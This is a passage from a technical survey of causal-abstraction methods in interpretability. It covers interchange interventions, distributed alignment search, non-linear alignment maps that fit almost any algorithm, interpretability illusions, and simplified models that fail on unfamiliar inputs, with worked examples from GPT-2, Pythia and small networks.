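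The neurons hold a copy of $(p, q)$ rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and then rotates back, all 16 swaps succeed. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation:

1. Choose a variable of the algorithm, a site in the network (usually a layer and a token position), and the number of dimensions $k$ that the variable may occupy.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the site.
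3. Replace the base's activations with $h' = h_b + R^{\mathsf T}R\,(h_s - h_b)$, where the rows of $R$ are $k$ orthogonal directions of length 1. This copies the source's values along those directions and leaves the rest alone.
4. Continue the run from $h'$ and compare the output with the algorithm's output after the same swap.
5. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to make the outputs agree more often, without changing the network's weights.
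6. Compute the IIA, preferably on new pairs of inputs.

A variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions to use.

Networks rarely match an algorithm on every swap, so researchers use approximate abstraction. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the largest disagreement across all the interventions considered. By that standard, the alignment with the first neuron fails completely because one swap gives the wrong answer. *Causal Abstraction* allows an average over a chosen distribution of interventions, as in IIA. An average is less strict, but doesn't show which swaps failed. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA also evaluates only the algorithm's output, not its variables or their connections.

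### An algorithm without intermediate steps

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on a logic task with a known answer. Each input has six tokens, $t_0$ to $t_5$, and the answer depends on three comparisons, each true about half the time:

- $o_1$: $t_2$ and $t_4$ differ;
- $o_2$: $t_0$ and $t_5$ differ;
- $o_3$: $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the same.

The answer is $o_5 = (o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$, where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". The network got 99.7% of test inputs right. It learned only from inputs and answers, so it could equally have computed $(o_1 \vee o_3) \wedge (o_2 \vee o_3)$, which always gives the same result.

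The researchers deliberately started from an algorithm whose only variable is the answer, $o_5$. Under this algorithm, the network should give the source's answer after a swap. DAS with a single dimension found a near-perfect alignment at the end of the prompt, as expected, but it also found an alignment with an IIA of about 0.78 at an earlier site (token position 77, layer 7).

Li and colleagues do not work out what score to expect there, but one can calculate it. Suppose the early site carries $o_3$ and nothing else, and write $o_4$ for $o_1 \wedge o_2$, which is true a quarter of the time. After the swap, the network combines the base's $o_4$ with the source's $o_3$. If the source's $o_3$ is true, both the network and the algorithm say "true". If it is false, the network outputs the base's $o_4$ while the algorithm predicts the source's $o_4$, and these agree with probability $(1/4)^2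 + (3/4)^2 = 5/8$. The expected IIA is

$$\frac12 + \frac12 \cdot \frac58 = \frac{13}{16} \approx 0.81$$

A site that carries no information also gets a fairly high score, because the network still gives the base's answer, which matches the source's answer with probability $(5/8)^2 + (3/8)^2 = 34/64$, or about 0.53.

To remove this free credit, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, singled out what they call impactful pairs, for which the swap should change the answer. The last column below applies the same idea to the logic task:

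| What the site carries | Expected IIA, all swaps | Expected IIA, swaps that should change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0 |
| Only $o_4$ | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Only $o_3$ | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| The answer, $o_5$ | 1 | 1 |

The observed 0.78 is closest to the row for $o_3$. Li and colleagues also searched for each variable separately and found $o_3$ at this site. That makes sense for a model that processes tokens from left to right, because $o_3$ is the only comparison it can complete before it reaches the last two tokens.

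### Groups of interchangeable inputs

Nobody knows the formula in a real network, so nobody could draw up that table. Li and colleagues propose a four-step diagnosis that starts from the imperfect alignment.

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes don't count against the algorithm.
2. Find an alignment, for example with DAS.
3. Treat each input as a point in a graph, and connect two inputs if swaps in both directions give the output that the algorithm predicts. Then look for large groups in which nearly all pairs are connected.
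4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, either from properties that people have labelled or from SAE latents at the site.

If every pair in a group is connected, the algorithm is exactly right on those inputs, at least for this kind of swap. Finding the largest such group is NP-hard, and a few failures would break up an otherwise fully connected group. The researchers therefore use a greedy search and accept groups with at least 98% of the possible connections.

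On the logic task, $o_4$ was false for all inputs in the first group and true for all in the second. When $o_4$ is false, the answer is $o_3$, so a site that carries $o_3$ carries the whole answer. Swaps between the groups often fail because they mix inputs with different values of $o_4$, and the site does not carry $o_4$. The grouping therefore suggests that $o_4$ is the missing variable. Classifiers could predict a new input's group from either the truth values of the comparisons or SAE latents.

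However, a group can have high IIA even if the site carries no information. Swaps at such a site would never change the answer, so grouping inputs by their answer would produce two groups with perfect IIA. The second group is weak evidence for this reason: when $o_4$ is true, the answer is always "true", so no swap within the group should change it. The first group is better evidence because $o_3$ varies within it, so about half of its swaps should change the answer, and they do. Geiger, Lu and colleagues addressed this problem by requiring each group to contain at least one pair whose swap changes the answer, but this is a weak requirement for a large group.

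Li and colleagues then added $o_4$ to the algorithm and repeated the procedure. DAS found a near-perfect alignment for $o_4$ at position 81, layer 7, and a weaker one at position 78, layer 5. At the weaker site, $o_1$ was false throughout the main group. This suggested splitting $o_4$ into $o_1$ and $o_2$, which completed the algorithm.

The groups are weaker evidence in this second round. If $o_1$ is false, so is $o_4$, and swapping one false value for another should have no effect. The search for individual variables gives better support, since it found $o_1$ at the same site. The baseline also rises, because $o_4$ affects the answer only when $o_3$ is false. By the same kind of calculation as before, the expected IIA is now 0.88 for a site that carries $o_1$ and 0.81 for a site that carries nothing, so a score of 0.81, which was promising in the first round, is no longer evidence that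 a site carries anything.

Li and colleagues conclude that the network computes $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$ rather than the equivalent formula. The main evidence for this is the near-perfect alignment for $o_4$, a step that the other formula doesn't have. This reasoning depends on the assumptions that a rotation is the right kind of alignment map and that no rival algorithm fits as well.

### Combining partial algorithms

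Since the first tests of this kind, researchers have looked for subsets of inputs on which the proposed algorithm correctly describes the model. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) describes a BERT model that judges whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. The proposed algorithm determines how the two differing words are related (every pug is a dog, for example) and reverses the result if the sentence contains a negation. After about 7 million swaps at one site, a greedy search found four groups on which the algorithm was right, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

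These groups are small, since 7 million pairs correspond to about 2,600 examples, but they are not accidents. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 examples would be below $10^{-8}$. The researchers list several possible reasons for the limited success. BERT might store the relation at different sites for different inputs, whole activation vectors might be too coarse a unit, or the greedy search might have missed larger groups.

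*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* addresses whether an analysis in which 70% of swaps succeed is mostly right or completely misleading, and proposes assigning different inputs to different algorithms. In a GPT-2 model that adds three numbers, each number had its own subspace up to layer 4, and only the total was left by layer 11. In the layers between, several partial sums had intermediate scores, as if the network had done more of the addition for some inputs than for others. A combined algorithm can represent this by treating the first two numbers as already added for some inputs and no numbers as added for the rest.

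The method can also assign any input to a trivial algorithm that contains only the final answer. This algorithm had perfect IIA at every layer because the site covered all the tokens, and so everything the output depends on. Li and colleagues' output-only algorithm could fail because their site was a single token position. Since the trivial algorithm explains nothing, the paper reports both IIA and strength, which is the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial algorithm.

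On a second task, with logical formulas, no single algorithm covered more than half of the 64 inputs when every swap had to succeed. One combination of algorithms covered 75% and another 88%. When the required IIA was lowered to 0.8, each algorithm covered all the inputs on its own, so IIA can't be used to choose between them at that threshold.

Combining algorithms has two drawbacks. The procedure assigns inputs to algorithms based on which swaps succeeded, and it tests swaps only among inputs assigned to the same algorithm. If the inputs split evenly between two algorithms, about half of all pairs go untested. The classifier in Li and colleagues' fourth step addresses the first problem, because a group produced only by this selection should be hard to predict on new inputs. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) learns the algorithm along with its alignment map instead of relying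 on a guessed one. It includes a proof that, under regularity conditions, a bound on the approximation error shrinks in proportion to the training objective.

### Finding an item in a long list

Several mechanisms in a language model can contribute to the same output. For example, a model might be given the prompt "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" Earlier studies, which mostly used lists of two or three people, suggested that models find the position of the person in the question and then retrieve the item at that position.

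Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this with longer lists and with swaps that separate three possible mechanisms. They used the prompt above as the base and "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" as the source, then copied the last token's activations from the source into the base. If the copied activations carry a position (second in the list), the model should answer "jam". If they carry the name Ann, it should answer "ale". If they carry a pointer to the source's answer, it should answer "pie".

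With 20 people in the list, position determined the answer near the start and the end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There the model relied more on the name and the pointer, or picked an item close to the right position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three mechanisms in one formula for the score of item $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

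Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the items indicated by position, name and pointer. The first term is a bell curve, so position also favours neighbouring items, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. The last two terms each favour a single item. The researchers fitted the weights and the width to the results of some swaps and tested the formula on others, comparing whole probability distributions on a scale from 0 to 1:

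| Algorithm | Similarity to the model's predictions |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, but position favours exactly one item | 0.85 |
| Position only, favouring exactly one item | 0.44 |
| All items equally likely | 0.50 |

The position-only algorithm did worse than assuming nothing. It lacked two variables and treated position as exact, although the model represents position imprecisely. Studies whose inputs mentioned only two or three people gave little sign of these problems, because the algorithm approximates the model well over such a short range.

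Li and colleagues applied their diagnosis to the position-only algorithm, using lists of ten and the same small Gemma model. Only 24% of pairs were interchangeable. The good group was mainly questions about the first three people and the last, and the bad group was mainly questions about the fourth to the ninth. A classifier that selected good inputs by this rule alone gave an IIA of 90% among them, with 81% of pairs connected. (A pair is connected only if the interventions succeed in both directions, and $0.9^2 = 0.81$.) A classifier that used SAE latents gave an IIA of 98%, with 97% of pairs connected.

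The procedure thus located the failures without a plot of the score for each position, but it did not show that the missing mechanisms were the name and the pointer. To identify them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed pairs of prompts on which the three mechanisms predict different answers.

### Cities and their languages

Li and colleagues' third case is harder to interpret. They looked for a subspace in Llama 3.1 8B that stores the language of a city but not its country, continent or other attributes. They trained a version of DAS so that swapping the subspace would change the model's answer about the language but not its other answers. On held-out cities, the IIA for language was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were interchangeable.

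The diagnosis separated the cities into a mostly English-speaking group and a mostly Spanish-speaking group, each with an IIA of around 98%, and a remainder with a very low IIA. A classifier based on SAE latents predicted which group a new city belonged to with 90% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the subspace separates a few large language clusters but does not represent language in general.

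We would also expect these groups from a subspace that carries no information about language. Every swap would leave the answer unchanged, so swaps between two English-speaking cities would succeed, because the answer should stay "English", and swaps between an English-speaking and a French-speaking city would fail. The overall IIA would equal the share of pairs with the same language. The subspace would also perfectly satisfy the half of the training objective that requires other attributes to stay unchanged. The classifier can't rule this out, because it uses the full activations at the site and can recognise English-speaking cities whatever the subspace contains. Scoring only swaps between cities with different languages would be more informative.

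### Noise, wrong sites and perfect scores

An intermediate IIA can also come from noise. Suppose a site in the logic task transferred the complete answer on a random 53% of swaps and had no effect on the others. Its IIA would again be 0.78, although no variable is missing. But the groups in the graph would follow the final answer instead of $o_4$, because swaps between inputs with the same answer would always succeed.

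A correct algorithm can also have a low IIA if it is tested at the wrong site. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to compute whether $(w = x) = (y = z)$, which is true when the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An algorithm that first computes the two equalities had an IIA of up to 1.00 in the network's first layer, but at most 0.67 in the second and 0.53 in the third. Guessing gives 0.50. Even in the first layer, the best alignment from a brute-force search over groups of neurons scored only 0.60. A researcher who had tried only the second layer, or only groups of neurons, might have rejected a correct algorithm.

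In 2020, the same researchers had studied the task of judging sentences that differ in one word. Swapping whole vectors at one site supported the algorithm on groups of at most 98 examples. When they returned to the task with distributed alignment search (DAS), a subspace in layer 9 of a BERT model reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.00 for the relation between the two words. The earlier result was therefore probably due more to the choice of site and units than to the algorithm.

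The subspace achieved this perfect score even though it stored the two words, from which later layers could still compute their relation. The researchers showed this by training a second rotation inside the subspace, which let them swap the identity of a single word with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The same test on the equality network gave an IIA of about 0.51, no better than chance, so that network had apparently computed the equality and discarded the objects. The IIA for the relation could not distinguish these cases because swapping both words together has the same effect on the output as swapping their relation.

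## Causal abstraction when the alignment map may take any form

In the network that compares two pairs of objects, the correct algorithm scored close to chance in the third layer when distributed alignment search (DAS) could only rotate the activations. Alignment maps that can also bend the activation space eliminate these low scores, but they do the same for algorithms that the network does not use and for networks with random weights. With such maps, a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore no longer evidence about the network.

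### A map that does the network's work

An alignment map can be any reversible function $\varphi$ that turns the activations at a site into the same number of new coordinates. A swap copies some of these coordinates from the source into the base, and $\varphi^{-1}$ turns the result back into activations. DAS is the special case where $\varphi$ is a rotation.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small circuit that shows what a more flexible map can do. The task is again to take two pairs of inputs and decide whether the inputs match in both pairs or in neither. The circuit stores two bits. The first, $d_1$, is 1 if the first pair matches. The second, $d_2$, is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four inputs in one step. The output copies $d_2$, and nothing uses $d_1$.

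Suppose a researcher proposes that the circuit compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the two results. This is wrong, because $d_1$ has no effect on the output. But consider the map

$$b_1 = d_1, \qquad b_2 = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d_1 = d_2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The new bit $b_2$ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. The map is reversible because $d_2$ is 1 exactly when $b_1$ and $b_2$ are equal. If both pairs match in the base, then $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and copying $b_1 = 0$ from a source whose first pair differs changes $(b_1, b_2)$ to $(0, 1)$. The inverse map $\varphi^{-1}$ turns this into $d_1 = 0$ and $d_2 = 0$, and the output changes to "no", as the algorithm predicts. The circuit's output agrees with the algorithm's for every base and source, so the IIA is 100%. However, the final comparison takes place in $\varphi^{-1}$, and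 the circuit never performs it.

### Why a perfect map nearly always exists

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such maps exist for almost any network and any algorithm for the same task. The theorem has five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely meet this condition, ignoring rounding.
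3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that makes the network produce it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

There is then an alignment map for which every swap has the predicted effect, for any variable or combination of variables.

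The proof is easiest to see with one variable at one layer. There are only countably many activation vectors to encode but uncountably many real numbers, so $\varphi$ can give each vector a code in which each coordinate alone identifies the input. After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base, and together they determine what the algorithm would output. This mixed code never occurs in an ordinary run, so $\varphi^{-1}$ can map it to any unused activation vector. The third condition guarantees that at least one such vector leads to the desired output, and $\varphi^{-1}$ is defined to map the mixed code to it.

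The map is therefore a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. With $N$ inputs there are $N^2$ pairs of base and source, and the network's answer matters only for the $N$ pairs in which the base and source are the same input. The fifth condition is necessary for a perfect score, but for 1,000 inputs these pairs are only 0.1% of the total, so with this construction a network that got every input wrong could still have an IIA of 99.9%.

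Putnam in 1988 and Searle in 1992 raised a similar problem in philosophy. They argued that almost any object implements almost any computation if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed. One reply was that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to each other. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because the maps it constructs also meet this causal requirement.

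### Learned maps on small networks

The theorem does not show that training can find these maps, or that they work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested both with three kinds of map. With the identity map, a greedy search chooses individual neurons to swap. The linear map is the kind DAS uses. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network, or RevNet, which splits a vector into halves and repeatedly adds a learned function of one half to the other. Subtracting the same functions in reverse order recovers the original vector, so the map is reversible however complicated the functions are.

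They first returned to the equality task, with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. Linear maps gave the familiar pattern of much lower scores in the third layer. With a ten-layer RevNet, the scores on held-out swaps were close to perfect in every layer. The RevNet results give no sign that the network discards the two equalities after computing them early, though a researcher who used linear maps might conclude that it does.

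The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would give 50%. Simpler maps did worse at first and improved as the network trained.

A second task gives clearer evidence, because the researchers knew which algorithm the network used. The inputs are three pairs of vectors. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ mean that the first, second and third pair match. The answer is $(A \wedge B) \vee (B \wedge C)$, which always equals $B \wedge (A \vee C)$. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the intermediate steps of the first formula in its second layer, and another to store those of the second. They then tested both formulas on both networks:

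| Network trained to use | Formula tested | IIA, linear map | IIA, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(A \wedge B) \vee (B \wedge C)$ | the same | near 1 | near 1 |
| $(A \wedge B) \vee (B \wedge C)$ | $B \wedge (A \vee C)$ | about 0.75 | near 1 |
| $B \wedge (A \vee C)$ | the same | near 1 | near 1 |
| $B \wedge (A \vee C)$ | $(A \wedge B) \vee (B \wedge C)$ | about 0.65 | near 1 |

Linear maps identified the right formula both times, while the non-linear map could not distinguish the two formulas. However, the training favoured linear maps because it placed the intermediate steps in fixed groups of neurons. If it had stored them in a non-linear code, tests with linear maps might have rejected both formulas.

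### An algorithm that flexible maps did not fit

One result in the equality task seems to contradict the theorem. For an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable and then computes the answer in one step, IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map.

The theorem implies that a perfect map exists if the network meets the conditions, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason the RevNet had not found one. The RevNet's IIA on its training swaps did not exceed 0.55 when there were 1.28 million of them, but exceeded 0.99 when there were only 1,000. This suggests that the RevNet could memorise a small set of swaps but lacked the capacity to memorise a large one.

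The information was still there, since no two of 1.28 million random inputs had the same activations in any of ten repetitions. But the network had moved many inputs very close together. In the third layer, the closest activations that led to different outputs were about 270 times as far apart as the closest activations overall. For the raw inputs, that ratio was 2. To swap the identity of the first object, a map therefore has to magnify differences that the network has almost removed.

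In practice, a flexible map fits some algorithms better than others. Its failures depend on what the network has made hard to recover, as well as on the map's size and training. Sutter and colleagues found that this algorithm scored somewhat higher during the first half of the network's training than later, especially in the third layer. This may be because the network gradually discarded details that the task doesn't need, though they did not test this explanation.

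### Language models that cannot do the task

The next experiments used the indirect object identification task. Given "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", a model should continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Swapping this variable should make the model switch to the other name.

Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, swapping half of the coordinates in a middle layer. A RevNet map reached an IIA of essentially 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. It also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which never learn the task, but less well than with their randomly initialised versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of these small models become concentrated in a few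 directions late in training, which makes the necessary information harder to reach.

A model that cannot pick the right name in an ordinary run picks it reliably after a swap. The ability has to come from the map, which was trained on a million swaps labelled with the algorithm's answers. An easy check is to compare the IIA with the model's own accuracy. If the IIA is much higher, the map is probably doing part of the task. Linear maps sometimes failed this check too.

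The researchers repeated the analysis of the 410M model at checkpoints throughout training. The model started to learn the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet had near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the randomly initialized one. A four-layer RevNet did nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later. Linear maps came close only at the end of training, and their IIA rose roughly as the model's accuracy did. The eight-layer map alone would not have distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not.

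These maps can be hard to find. For the random 31M model, the map's training loss plateaued for about 2,000 steps and then fell suddenly. Sutter and colleagues could not align one of five versions of the 410M model trained from different seeds, even with a RevNet, although it had learned the task. They attribute this to poor tuning of the map. A low IIA with a flexible map is therefore also weak evidence against an algorithm.

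### Linear maps can use pathways that are normally inactive

Restricting the map to rotations excludes lookup tables, but a linear swap can still produce the right output in a way that the network never does by itself. Makelov and colleagues described such cases in 2023 and called them interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, work through their toy example. A network takes a number $x$ and has three hidden units with values

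$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first unit holds $x$, but the output ignores it. The second unit would affect the output but is always 0. The third unit carries the signal. Take a base with $x = 1$ and a source with $x = 5$:

| What the swap copies from the source | State after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
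| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row combines two units that have no effect when swapped separately. The base and the source differ by 4 in the first unit, so they differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along the diagonal direction. Adding this difference raises the first and second units by 2 each. The swap therefore reads $x$ from a unit that does not affect the output and writes it to one that is normally inactive. This direction scores as well as the third unit, so IIA cannot distinguish them.

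The same can happen in a transformer's MLP blocks, where the output weights ignore many directions in the space of neurons. A learned direction $v$ can be written as

$$v = v_{\text{null}} + v_{\text{row}}$$

where the output weights ignore $v_{\text{null}}$ and respond to $v_{\text{row}}$. If the base and the source differ mainly along $v_{\text{null}}$, swapping along $v$ transfers that difference to $v_{\text{row}}$, where it affects the output. Makelov and colleagues therefore proposed repeating the swap along $v_{\text{row}}$ alone. If the effect becomes much smaller, they count the original result as an illusion.

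Wu and colleagues object that this test rejects good explanations. In the toy network, the test reduces the output for the third unit from 5 to 1.8, even though both sides agree that this unit carries the signal. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the diagonal direction, so the suspicious direction does better than the third unit.

This objection depends on the length of $v_{\text{row}}$, which is less than 1 in the calculation. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues rescaled it to length 1, and expect the rescaling to make the apparent illusion larger. But with a length of 1, the swap gives an output of 5 for both directions, so the test flags neither. The toy example shows that the test can fail to separate the two directions, but it is poor evidence that the rescaled test rejects genuine directions.

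They also reject the word "illusion" and see such cases as facts about the geometry of the network's representations, though they agree that these will be common in MLP blocks. The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. Either direction can control the output, but someone who wants to know how the network ordinarily produces its output needs the third unit, and has to look at which units vary and which ones the output uses.

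The evidence from real models is less clear. Makelov and colleagues searched the MLP layers of GPT-2 for a single direction that stores the position of the right name in the name task. They measured how far the swaps reduced the gap between the two names' scores, but this gap can shrink without the answer changing. Wu and colleagues report an IIA between 0% and 4.2%, while GPT-2 itself gets 91.6% right, and they regard an IIA of 4% as a failure to find anything. If they are right, the experiment doesn't show that directions with a high IIA are often misleading.

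### Many perfect explanations of XOR

Even without a learned map, several algorithms can fit the same network perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two small hidden layers to compute the XOR of two bits. One algorithm for XOR is "$a$ or $b$, but not both", and another is "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". The two have different intermediate steps, so a network could in principle use only one of them.

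The networks were small enough for the researchers to search extensively. For each algorithm, they tried sets of neurons and ways of dividing the neurons' activations into 0 and 1. In one network with three neurons per hidden layer, they tested just two algorithms and found 159 alignments with an IIA of 1, after removing redundant ones. Both algorithms had such alignments, and at least one had many in different places.

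They also tried the opposite order, first looking for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then interpreting the neurons in those parts as logic gates. In the same network, 85 parts computed XOR perfectly, and they had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve this problem, since rejecting a different algorithm for using one more node seems arbitrary.

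XOR is an easy test to pass. Apart from added noise, it has only four inputs and therefore 16 pairs of base and source, so many wrong alignments can pass by chance. Larger tasks are stricter tests. To see whether the problem persists, the researchers trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. They could not search the whole network, and they counted only circuits here, not algorithms. The result shows that realistic input alone does not make an explanation unique, but it does not show how many algorithms would fit a language model.

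The task is therefore non-identifiable in the sense of the first section. Flexible maps make this much worse because they allow perfect alignments with algorithms that would fail under simple maps.

### Which maps to allow

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but every algorithm fits if the maps are unrestricted. They know of no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes, and compare the problem to the unresolved debate about how powerful a probe should be.

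The simplest policy is to allow only rotations, which are linear maps. A variable may still occupy several dimensions. For example, if a model represents days of the week on a circle, a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle, and a swap can replace the whole plane. Geiger and colleagues write that no one has yet found a causal variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear map. But most searches have used linear tools, which would not find one. Small recurrent networks with onion codes do contain such variables, since no rotation can separate the positions of the tokens.

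*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, October 2026) proves which changes of coordinates are guaranteed to preserve every correct abstraction in which each concept has its own block of coordinates. These changes consist of a reversible recoding within each block, linear or not, followed by a rearrangement of the coordinates. Any other change breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may preserve others.

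The counterexample replaces two bits $(x_1, x_2)$ with $(x_1 \oplus x_2,\, x_2)$, where $\oplus$ means XOR. Setting $x_1$ to 0 then means copying the second new bit into the first, so the result depends on the current state. The map in the two-bit circuit at the start of this section mixes its bits in the same way. By this standard, a map can safely bend the space within a block, but mixing blocks is risky. However, the theorem takes the blocks as given, so a researcher can't use it to determine which blocks a network uses. If the blocks are single neurons, most rotations mix them too.

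Instead of choosing one alignment map, a researcher can report the IIA for a series of increasingly complex maps. For the 410M Pythia model, this would show that the random version needs a deep RevNet, while the trained version needs only one layer or almost none. The random network provides a baseline for computation, which is needed to judge whether two layers are few or many.

The curve does not provide a cut-off. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to believe that the representation here is linear, because linear IIA closely matches the model's accuracy, but that they cannot justify this formally. The order of the maps is also partly conventional, since a function that is simple for a RevNet may be complicated for another kind of reversible network.

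A lookup table should fail on inputs it has no entries for. The main experiment on names used new test sentences but reused the names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the algorithm with the random 410M model, even with a RevNet. The trained model still had perfect IIA with a RevNet and fairly high IIA with a linear map. Of all the experiments with flexible maps, this one separates the two models most clearly, and it requires only a different split of the data.

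A test of generalisation has to change something that the map might have relied on, such as the names, and a researcher has to guess what that is. New inputs of the same kind are not enough. In the equality task, the objects were random vectors, so the test objects had never appeared in training, and the map still reached over 80% on a random network. It had apparently learned a general way to compare vectors. Held-out swaps also did not distinguish the two formulas for the three pairs.

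Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem by distinguishing implementation from explanation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm if any map aligns the two, because such a map provides control over the output. But they argue that not every implementation explains the network's behaviour. People usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in new situations or after further training, and for that the map should follow how the network encodes and uses information. Linear maps are a reasonable first guess, because later layers can easily use linearly encoded information.

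They add that the maps in the theorem are hard to learn, and that even multi-layer reversible networks (RevNets) could not learn them. That is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but RevNets learned near-perfect maps for most of the other algorithms, so the difficulty of learning these maps is not a reliable safeguard.

They also do not offer a procedure for recognising a network's own code. Checking whether the states after a swap resemble those in ordinary runs is not a reliable test. The proof does rely on states that the network never reaches, but swapping the third unit in the toy network also gives a state that never occurs in an ordinary run, (1, 0, 5), even though that unit carries the signal.

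Prediction is easier to test. Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to find the variables behind a model's answers and then predicted whether the model would be right on altered versions of a task. One task asks whether a price lies between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira. If the lira price sets the same internal variable as a dollar price did, the model will probably answer correctly, whereas a lookup table built from dollar prices would have no entry for the lira price.

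## Simplified models tested on inputs unlike those they were fitted to

The line that fitted the parabola well between 0 and 1 failed on unfamiliar inputs, as does a lookup table that covers only dollar prices. Researchers normally measure the fidelity of a distilled tree or other surrogate on new inputs similar to those it was fitted to, which do not reveal such faults. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested for these faults directly. They trained small transformers on data they controlled, simplified the models, and compared each simplified model with its original on several kinds of new input.

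### Balanced brackets

In the main experiment, the models read strings of balanced brackets, such as `([]{})`, and predicted the next symbol. The brackets came in 20 types, and the 200,000 training strings nested them at most 10 deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unclosed bracket. The researchers scored predictions only for closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets.

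The second of the two layers finds the partner using attention. It computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position up to that point. The dot product of the query with a key gives that position a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Positions with larger weights contribute more to the output. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

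- they projected the keys and queries, which have 32 dimensions, onto the few directions that captured most of their variation in 1,000 training strings;
- they replaced each key and query with the nearest of a small number of cluster centres, computed from the same strings;
- they kept the keys and queries but gave all the weight to the position with the highest score, which is called one-hot attention and requires no data.

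A plot of the leading directions showed the keys and queries arranged by nesting depth, which suggests that the model finds a bracket's partner by matching depths.

They measured agreement the same way as a tree's fidelity, and also measured how much the two sets of attention weights diverged.

| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Agreement with reduced or clustered keys and queries | Agreement with one-hot attention |
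|---|---|---|---|
| New strings with familiar bracket patterns | 100% | nearly 100% with only four dimensions | high |
| New bracket patterns | nearly 100% | clearly lower | high |
| Deeper nesting than in training | about 75% | clearly lower | lower |

The reduced models often fail on new bracket patterns where the original network succeeds, so anyone who relied on a reduced model would underestimate the network. One of the leading directions encodes whether the depth is odd or even. The reduced models tend to attend to a position that is wrong by an even number of steps, which suggests that they retain this coarse feature but lose some of the finer information about depth. On strings nested more than 10 deep, the network may also use directions that hardly vary in shallow strings, which a projection fitted to shallow strings would discard.

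### When the simplified model does better than the network

One-hot attention has the opposite fault. On the deeper strings it was slightly more accurate than the original, especially at the greatest depths.

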